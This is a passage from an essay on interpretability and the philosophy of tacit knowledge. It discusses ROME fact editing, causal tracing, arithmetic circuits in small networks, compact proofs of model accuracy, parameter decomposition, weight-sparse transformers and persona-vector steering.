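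### Davies's objection to neural networks

Davies developed his account with neural networks in mind and concluded that networks with distributed representations do not meet its conditions. As Budding explains, the account sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as the text going into and out of a language model does. Its processing must be causally systematic relative to patterns in those meanings. And inputs that are alike in meaning must share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. Davies called this last condition "syntactic structure", though it has little to do with grammar.

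The last condition is needed because a common factor must have something to respond to. In Evans's language, the ten sentences about John all contain the letter "a". In a network with distributed representations, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. In the standard example, if "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns, with no common part that stands for coffee, nothing ensures that the same part of the network processes both.

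This groups distributed networks with look-up tables. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) treats this as a reason to revise Davies's criterion and connects the revised version with the idea that several dispositions can share one categorical basis. The direct path in the absolute-value network is a simple example, since it contributes both to the network's disposition to return 3 for −3 and to its disposition to return 3 for 3.

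Others thought that rules could describe a network without explaining it. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) attributes a standard account of this kind to Paul Smolensky. On that account, rules describe an idealised subset of the network's behaviour, but no knowledge of the rules, even tacit, causes that behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, embodies the rules.

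Budding replies to Davies by weakening the condition of syntactic structure. She requires only that the network give inputs with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. She thinks that a language model's embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, does this, and that inputs that start with similar lists will tend to go through similar processing.

But inputs that are close together can still take different pathways. The original absolute-value network sends 0.1 through h1 and −0.1 through h2, yet it sends 1,000 through h1 as well, because the pathway depends on which side of a threshold an input falls on. Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm whether similar inputs take identical pathways, and she relies on experiments for indirect evidence that they do.

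There is a simpler reply to Davies when sentences share a word. Models like GPT-2 start with the same list of numbers for "coffee" wherever it occurs, then add information about its position. Context changes the list only in later layers. So "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" share a property at the input, and Davies's original condition could hold for them.

It could not hold in this way for two descriptions of the same thing that have no words in common, so their shared property would have to arise inside the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one candidate, a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge by name, for the phrase "the coloured bridge in SF", for references to the bridge in other languages, and for pictures of it. If later parts of the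 model use this feature in the same way each time, it could be a causal common factor for many differently worded questions about the bridge.

### Rewriting a fact

Budding's main evidence that language models are causally systematic comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They wanted to know where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and whether they could change it there.

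They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find the fact. They ran the model on a sentence about the Space Needle, then ran it again after adding random noise to the numbers for the words "Space Needle", which usually made the model's answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the activations from the original run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

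Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's state only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, feedforward blocks had a much larger effect (6.6 points at their peak) than attention (1.6).

Meng and colleagues therefore suggested that feedforward blocks in the middle layers work as a memory that takes in a representation of a subject and outputs facts about it. They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of a single block. ROME treats one table of weights in the block, W, as a store of keys and values. A key k is the list of numbers that represents a subject, and Wk is the value that the block returns for it.

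To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first computed its key, k*, by averaging over texts that ended with its name. They then searched for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris", and changed W so that it returned v* for k*. For any key k, the edited block returns

Wk + s(k) × (v* − Wk*)

where s(k) measures how much k overlaps with k*, after a correction for how the model's keys usually vary. For the Space Needle itself, s is 1, so the two terms in Wk* cancel and leave v*. If another tower's key had an s of 0.1, its value would shift by a tenth as much. The edit should therefore have its full effect on the Space Needle and little effect on subjects whose keys hardly overlap with its key.

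Meng and colleagues tried this with thousands of false statements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They checked whether the new answer carried over to rewordings of the statement, and whether the model kept the old answer for "neighbours", similar subjects for which it was still correct. For example, if they changed the model's answer about which country Paris is in, it should still have answered that Marseille is in France.

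| Model | Rewordings: new answer beats old, before edit | Rewordings: after edit | Neighbours: old answer beats new, before edit | Neighbours: after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 24.7% | 96.4% | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 18.6% | 99.1% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

These figures count a case as a success if one answer is even slightly more probable than the other. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one on the wording used for the edit and 62.7 points more probable on rewordings, so the edit carried over substantially but not completely. The neighbours also need checking, because ordinary further training of one layer of GPT-J did nearly as well as ROME on rewordings, at 96.6%, but preserved the right answer for the neighbours in only 10.3% of cases.

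ROME's edits affected most rewordings of a fact but few neighbouring facts, as Budding would expect if each edit had changed a causal common factor. She argues that if the model had memorised every sentence separately, changing one would not have affected the others.

The rewordings are an easier test than they seem, because they all keep the subject's exact name. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of "The Space Needle" can't depend on the words that follow. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle can be found in" therefore give the edited block the same key, and it returns the same value. The model's design doesn't guarantee that later layers will get "Paris" from that value however the sentence continues, so the results do support a common factor. They don't show whether the edit would carry over to a sentence that described the tower without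 naming it.

A more serious problem is that an edit can create a common cause where there wasn't one. Suppose a model has memorised five sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, each with a separate cause. We add one unit that responds to the tower's name and strongly raises the score of "Rome". All five answers change, and answers about other buildings stay the same. The model passes Budding's test, although the five original answers had no common cause. So success on rewordings is good evidence that the *edited* model has a common cause for its new answers. To show that the original answers had one, researchers would have to remove something already in the model and find that all the answers failed together.

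Editing one fact can also change a model's output about related facts. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, it generated text stating that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Budding mentions a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then generated text about people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it. These continuations fit the new fact, but Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible further claims with no basis in evidence.

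In one respect, the edits carry over less than one would expect. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits, though most people would regard them as two ways of stating one fact. If the model has a common factor here, it covers only sentences that name the Space Needle and leave the city to be filled in, not all sentences about where the Space Needle is.

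### Finding a fact and changing it

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where the model stores that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit across the same range of layers.

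The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

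Meng and colleagues reported that tracing and editing pointed to the same middle layers, but they compared averages over many facts. Those averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where editing it will work best.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, then by 1, then by 1 again. It doubles numbers because of the 2 in the first step. But we can make it triple them by changing the 2 to 3 or by changing either 1 to 1.5. All three edits work perfectly, even though two of them change steps that had nothing to do with the doubling.

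Budding discusses this study and accepts that causal tracing may not reliably locate common factors. She suggests that a factor may extend over several layers, so tracing finds only part of it. This is possible, but some of Hase and colleagues' checks count against it as a full explanation. The tracing and editing results did not agree any better when they edited five adjacent layers at once, to match the five restored in tracing, or when they looked only at facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

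They also tried tasks that seem to depend more on where the fact is, such as erasing or strengthening it. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The best result came from a rather artificial task, in which they trained the model to answer correctly even when they had added noise to the subject, as in tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Causal tracing shows which activations carry information about the Space Needle during a run, so it concerns an episode. Editing shows where a change to the weights can give the model a new disposition. Neither directly shows which weights are the basis of the disposition the model already has. Asking which weights those are is like asking about the 2 in the chain of multiplications, and the success of the other edits doesn't help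 to answer that.

These results weaken Budding's case without refuting it. GPT-J may well have a common factor for each fact about the Space Needle, but it would probably respond to ROME in much the same way even without one.

### Many narrow causes

Beckmann and Queloz also look for internal causes that unify many cases, and they rank them. A model may form a feature for one thing, such as the bridge, or learn facts that connect features. At the highest rank, which they call "principled understanding", it stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and develops a circuit that connects them. Their main example is a small network trained on modular addition (addition as on a clock face), which first memorised its training examples and later developed a general method.

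A simpler example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the model now reaches "Harry", two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Potter":

1. When the model processes the first "Potter", a head in an earlier layer looks at the token before it and records that "Potter" came after "Harry".
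2. When the model reaches the second "Harry", a head in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Harry", finds "Potter" and raises its score.

The same heads can complete "Marie Curie" or a repeated string of random tokens, so they are a causal common factor for a pattern that includes sequences the model has never received. Beckmann and Queloz don't count this as principled understanding, because the heads copy whatever came before and don't connect any facts. But it is an advantage for explaining a disposition that the heads copy regardless of content.

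Beckmann and Queloz say that large language models rarely rely on one such circuit for a task and normally use several different mechanisms in parallel. Their clearest example is ordinary addition. Drawing on Nikankin and colleagues (2025), among others, they describe models that add using a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each do part of the calculation. Some rules determine whether the sum is odd or even, or what its last digit is, while others estimate its size with varying precision. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92 and others determine its last digit.

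Rules like these can produce an exact answer. Suppose a network scores each possible answer as 10 minus its distance from a rough estimate of 92. It then adds 8 points to every answer that ends in 5, because 6 and 9 add up to 15.

| Possible answer | Score from the estimate | Score from the last digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 95 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 105 | −3 | 8 | 5 |

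The correct answer, 95, has the highest total. The network would answer 92 without the last-digit rule, and 95 would have no higher a total than 85 or 105 without the estimate.

This network falls between memorising every sum and having one cause for all of them. A network that memorised the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 stored answers. This one has a rule for each of the 100 pairs of last digits, and each rule applies to 100 sums. The rule for 6 and 9 is a causal common factor for 36 + 59, 46 + 29 and 98 others, but it has no role in 20 + 30.

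Evans and Davies would say that the network conforms to the rule of addition without tacitly knowing it, since no single state explains all its answers. It might tacitly know a narrower rule, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. That seems fair, but the network's disposition to add could still have an explanation. In the original absolute-value network, one hidden unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative numbers. Together with the output unit that adds their outputs, they fully explain the network's disposition. Many narrow causes can explain one disposition if together they cover all the relevant inputs and the explanation includes how they combine.

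Such an explanation can even be more informative than the general rule. If the rough estimate in the invented network were 101 instead of 92, 105 would get the highest score, and the answer would be wrong by exactly ten. Someone could predict this kind of mistake from the heuristics, but not from knowing only that the network adds.

A list of memorised answers can cover all the same inputs as the heuristics, but it explains a disposition less well. By Cummins's test, the list is a poor analysis because it has almost no organisation. Each answer works alone and would be the same if the rest were missing. The heuristics have to be combined, since neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough to settle on 95. Organisation is a matter of degree, and a very large set of heuristics that each applied to only two or three sums would explain little more than a list.

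Heuristics that work for every pair of two-digit numbers may fail for longer ones. If they do, they explain only a disposition to add two-digit numbers. A network with a single general method could also fail on long numbers, but we have less reason to expect success on one kind of sum to extend to another when a network uses separate heuristics.

Broad and narrow causes can also work together. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Its activations contain a record of what is on each of the 64 squares, and when researchers altered the record for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The record looks like a common factor for a huge number of positions. Beckmann and Queloz cite preliminary evidence that the model also depends on many local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just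 moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state.

Beckmann and Queloz don't think that relying on many separate mechanisms disqualifies a model from understanding. They argue that people need simple principles because they can't keep a thousand separate rules in mind, and that a language model has no such limit. Even if they are wrong about understanding, this difference is a reason not to assume that every regular pattern in a model's behaviour has one cause.

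Conversely, a model can have a general circuit but not behave as one would expect from that circuit alone. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, whatever the argument is about. Other mechanisms respond to whether the premises are plausible and can override this circuit, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. This resembles the "rogue" account from 1990, on which one part of a system embodies the rules and another doesn't. The circuit may be a causal common factor for judgements of validity, but the model's disposition to accept or reject arguments also depends on the competing mechanisms.

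## Can reading the weights explain behaviour on all inputs?

A network's dispositions persist when it isn't running, and so do its weights, so the weights are the obvious candidate for the basis of those dispositions. If researchers could work out from the weights what a network would do, they wouldn't have to test some prompts and hope that it behaved similarly on the rest. They can do this for the absolute-value network, whose weights and wiring are enough to prove what it returns for every number.

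A list of weights alone explains much less. Someone with all 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 XL can run the model on a sentence to see how it continues, but they could do that without looking at the weights. To explain a disposition, they would need a much shorter description of how the weights work together, and a reason to believe the description holds for every input. Researchers have come closest to this with small networks that do arithmetic.

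### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on modular addition. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it has to return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those first, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

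According to their analysis, the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds angles. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

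sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right remainder.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the hours are 30° apart. To add 8 and 6, the network would start with angles of 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

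With 113 numbers, one circle doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the rest. If k is 14, for instance, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 go almost exactly once round the circle. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If the five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would get about 1.4.

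Nanda and colleagues found the circles in the weights using Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The weights that turn each number into a list contained non-negligible waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The same five frequencies fitted the weights leading from the neurons to the output scores, leaving a remainder of less than 0.55% of those weights' overall size. Because the weights don't depend on the input, these facts hold for every pair of numbers.

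The activations also fitted this explanation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in activity. Five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. The ablations were perhaps more convincing. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions considerably worse, whereas removing everything else cut the network's loss (a measure of its error) by 70%.

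This explains the network's disposition to return the right remainder for any of the 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues could run the network on every pair to see its answers, so they needed the algorithm only to explain why it gave them. But an algorithm that accounts for 95% of the variation across all pairs could still be badly wrong about a few of them. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the neurons produce the products in the formulas but didn't explain how, which is puzzling because a ReLU unit can't directly multiply one input by another.

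### The clock and the pizza

Networks that add equally well might add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Some networks had ordinary attention, and others had attention that always gave both numbers equal weight. They concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which they call the Clock, and that the others used a different one, the Pizza.

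The Pizza algorithm also starts with points on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. For 8 and 6 on the 12-hour clock, the halfway point lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The score for each answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the two inputs, and it shrinks as the inputs get further apart. The second factor is the Clock's score.

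| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Score of the right answer, Clock | Score of the right answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on 1 + 7 because the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The algorithm needs absolute values rather than multiplication, which is an advantage because a pair of ReLU units can easily compute an absolute value.

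When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only three circles left, a network with ordinary attention still got every sum right, while one with constant attention got 91.4% right.

Other researchers have since disputed that there are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a single algorithm behind all such networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind, and grouped the neurons by frequency. Both networks had points filling a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, and in both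 the neurons were most active when the two inputs were close together. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

For more than two years, researchers who had every weight of some very small networks agreed on what the networks would answer but disagreed about which algorithm they were running. As with the rival circuits for XOR, the outputs alone don't show how a network is organised internally. Reading the weights shows this only if people group them in the right way.

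### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a way to test an explanation against every input. They use it to prove that the network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number, b. The proof has two parts:

1. A general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights of a network of this design happen to be.
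2. The calculation itself, carried out on the weights of the network in question. Its result is b.

The first part is short, so the proof is roughly as long as the calculation. A good explanation should let us prove a high b with a short calculation.

Researchers tried this on 151 small transformers, each trained to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks have one attention head and no feedforward blocks, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. They work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Even in a difficult case like 11, 12, 11, 11, the 12 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 11s combined.

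The simplest way to prove the network's exact accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues could do it only for inputs of up to four numbers.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network has only a few separate paths from input to output and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. Suppose the input is 40, 12, 25, 7. The last number, 7, has a special role because the network gives its answer from that position. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on all the simpler inputs made from 40, 7 and just one of the other two numbers, such as 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 25, 25, 7, then it must be right on the original input. They therefore need to check only the simpler inputs, of which there are far fewer.

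Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention grows with the size of the number. They consider all the numbers well below the largest one together and assume the worst effect any of them could have. If the network would still give the right answer under that assumption, it is right in all those cases. Otherwise, the proof counts all of them as errors, although the network may get most of them right.

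| What the proof uses | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, the growth of attention with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also, simplified versions of two sets of weights | 2 million | 61.0% |
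| The same simplifications, with cruder limits on their errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

A guarantee of 70.2% is a minimum, so the network may get more than 70.2% of inputs right. A good explanation can still produce a low guarantee, because the result also depends on the method used to bound the errors. Without one such method, which Gross and colleagues call "mean+diff", the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

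### What a proof tests

A compact proof addresses dispositions more directly than any other test in interpretability because it covers every input in the specified set, including those nobody will ever run. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, but that figure was an average over the prompts they tested. In their compact proofs, Gross and colleagues also assume the worst values that the unexplained parts could have, which is stricter than the usual ablations and prevents errors on different inputs from cancelling out.

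A limit on the proof's length is just as important, because running the network on every input establishes exactly what it is disposed to do without explaining why. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, describe such an exhaustive check as an interpretation that provides no understanding of the network's internal workings. Only a proof that is both short and tight shows that someone has found the organisation in the weights. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of any causal-mechanistic explanation. It uses the tightness of the guarantee to measure accuracy and the shortness of the proof to measure simplicity.

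Gross and colleagues offer some evidence on whether shorter proofs reflect more understanding of a network. They estimated how many free numbers each proof left to be filled in by calculation, and shorter proofs generally left fewer, from about a billion for the exhaustive proof to about 8,000 for most of the shortest ones. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation better. These are correlations in one very simple task, and they admit that their proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the networks.

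A more basic limitation is that a disposition has to be stated exactly before anyone can prove that a network has it. "Returns the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63" is exact, and so is its set of inputs. For "matches verbs to subjects in English", nobody can write down the full set of inputs or a formula for the right answer. A proof about verb agreement would have to cover a narrower disposition, perhaps one limited to a fixed grammar and vocabulary.

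Such a proof uses only weights and arithmetic, so Kaiser and Krickel could accept that it explains a disposition but deny that it describes a mechanism.

### Why small errors add up

The explanations of these networks are only approximately true, which weakens any guarantee that can be proved from them. Suppose a number is multiplied at each of ten steps, and an explanation estimates each multiplier to within 10%. In practice some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will largely cancel out. But a guarantee has to cover the case where all ten estimates are too low, and then the final number could be about 2.6 times what the explanation predicts.

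Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single attention head. Attention in their networks depends on several tables of weights multiplied together. Simplifying the product of these tables introduced only a small error. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, a network could have a disposition that has no short proof, even if the usual account of how the network works is broadly correct.

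Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition, which helped fill the gap that Nanda and colleagues had left. They studied networks with constant attention and asked how the neurons double the angle. They concluded that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under the curve. The exact area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network must compute.

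Yip and colleagues could then use the widths and positions of the rectangles to put an upper limit on the neurons' error for all pairs, without running the network on each pair. This guaranteed a relative error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. When they ran every pair as a check, the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The guarantee is much looser because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the researchers had no efficient way to calculate how much the resulting errors cancel out. They also trained 150 more networks to test how general the explanation was. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires.

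Nobody has yet proved anything comparable for a whole language model. One obstacle, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), is that each proof has to be written by hand. The paper shows how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations in many layers using one shared set of features. The method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single feedforward block in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. For the full model, the errors are so large that the guarantee is uninformative.

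Other researchers have settled for guarantees over a limited range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed ways to find circuits that provably agree with a network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the substitute networks, such as transcoders, that researchers use to find features in language models. They calculated how far a substitute could differ from the real model on a given sentence or any version of it with words swapped for synonyms.

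In GPT-2, the possible difference was so much larger in later layers that Ladner and Althoff think it arguably rules out meaningful interpretation there. Special training reduced the upper limit on this difference by about 90% in the layer they chose. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 whichever synonyms someone used. This may partly reflect GPT-2's sensitivity to wording, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. Their calculation also treats each layer separately, because methods of this kind can't yet handle the full model.

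### Splitting the weights into pieces

Explaining a larger model from its weights requires first deciding what its parts are. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple.

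A simple piece is one that looks for a single direction in its input and adds a single direction to its output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) puts this in terms of reading and writing. If W is a table of weights, the method looks for pairs of directions v and u such that

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For an input x, each piece measures how far x points along v and adds that amount of u to the layer's output. In the absolute-value network, the two pieces of the first layer could be the weights from x to h1 and from x to h2. Only the piece for h1 affects the network's output when x is positive, and only the piece for h2 does when x is negative.

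Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a stricter condition. On any input, it should be possible to remove the unneeded pieces in *any combination*, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Otherwise, pieces that cancel out could be counted as unneeded. If one piece adds 10 to the output and another subtracts 10, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 10. Under the stricter condition, both count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues could not test every combination, so during training they removed random combinations and also searched for the ones that changed the output most.

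Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token. Some pieces have clear roles. Two work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is", while others help choose between "his" and "her" or close brackets. They also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

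An explanation of how the model processed one token needs only about 205 of the 10,000 pieces, but an explanation of what it is disposed to do with text in general needs all of them, along with an account of when each one matters. In this method, a separate trained network estimates which pieces each input needs, so that part of the explanation is itself a set of weights that someone would have to interpret.

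Much also remains unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this by finding the point in the model's own training at which it performed as well as the decomposed version. With all the pieces in place, that point is 82% of the way through training. It drops to 27% when unneeded pieces are removed at random, and to between 8% and 12% when only the needed pieces are kept, depending on the threshold for counting a piece as needed. Performance is far worse when they search for damaging combinations of pieces to remove. After 20 steps of searching, the model's output was still not entirely nonsensical, but after 160 steps it bore little relation to the original.

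Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable. Still, the result shows that this decomposition is far from a proof, since Gross and colleagues' guarantees hold in the worst case, while this decomposition fails badly there. It describes much of what the model does with typical text, the broadest disposition in any of these studies, but offers no guarantee for any particular sentence.

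### Networks with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

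They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance with everything else in the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely harmed the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

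One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

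A circuit for closing lists led to a more informative test. The model has to produce one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list nested inside another. According to Gao and colleagues, it detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The model should then produce only one closing bracket.

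The full model did make this mistake when the list was long enough. It also made the opposite mistake, closing a simple list with two brackets, when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too. This is strong evidence that the circuit explains a disposition and not just the sampled runs, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors on kinds of input they hadn't used to find it. The explanation of the indirect-object task failed the same sort of test when "Mary" was repeated.

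The evidence still doesn't cover all inputs. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. The other 32 could matter in code unlike the test examples. Gao and colleagues checked the components on the full range of training text and found that only some kept exactly the same meaning. The bracket circuit is more entangled. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the smaller contributors that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

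These findings may not apply to the models people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but don't show that they use it in the same way.

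*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in an ordinary model used for comparison. However, one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each, so finding out what it does in one circuit explains only part of what it disposes the network to do.

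## Do features that steer character traits explain those traits?

Nobody can define malice or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right) exactly enough to prove that a network has it, but people who talk to language models care about such traits. Researchers have found directions in the activations that make these traits stronger or weaker, which does not by itself show that the traits consist in those directions.

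### How to compute a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" in 2025. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the recipe. The researchers write five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the trait and one to avoid it. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, which makes 200 answers. For each answer, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all its tokens. The persona vector v is a difference between averages:

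v = (average for answers that show the trait) − (average for answers that don't)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer as it writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.

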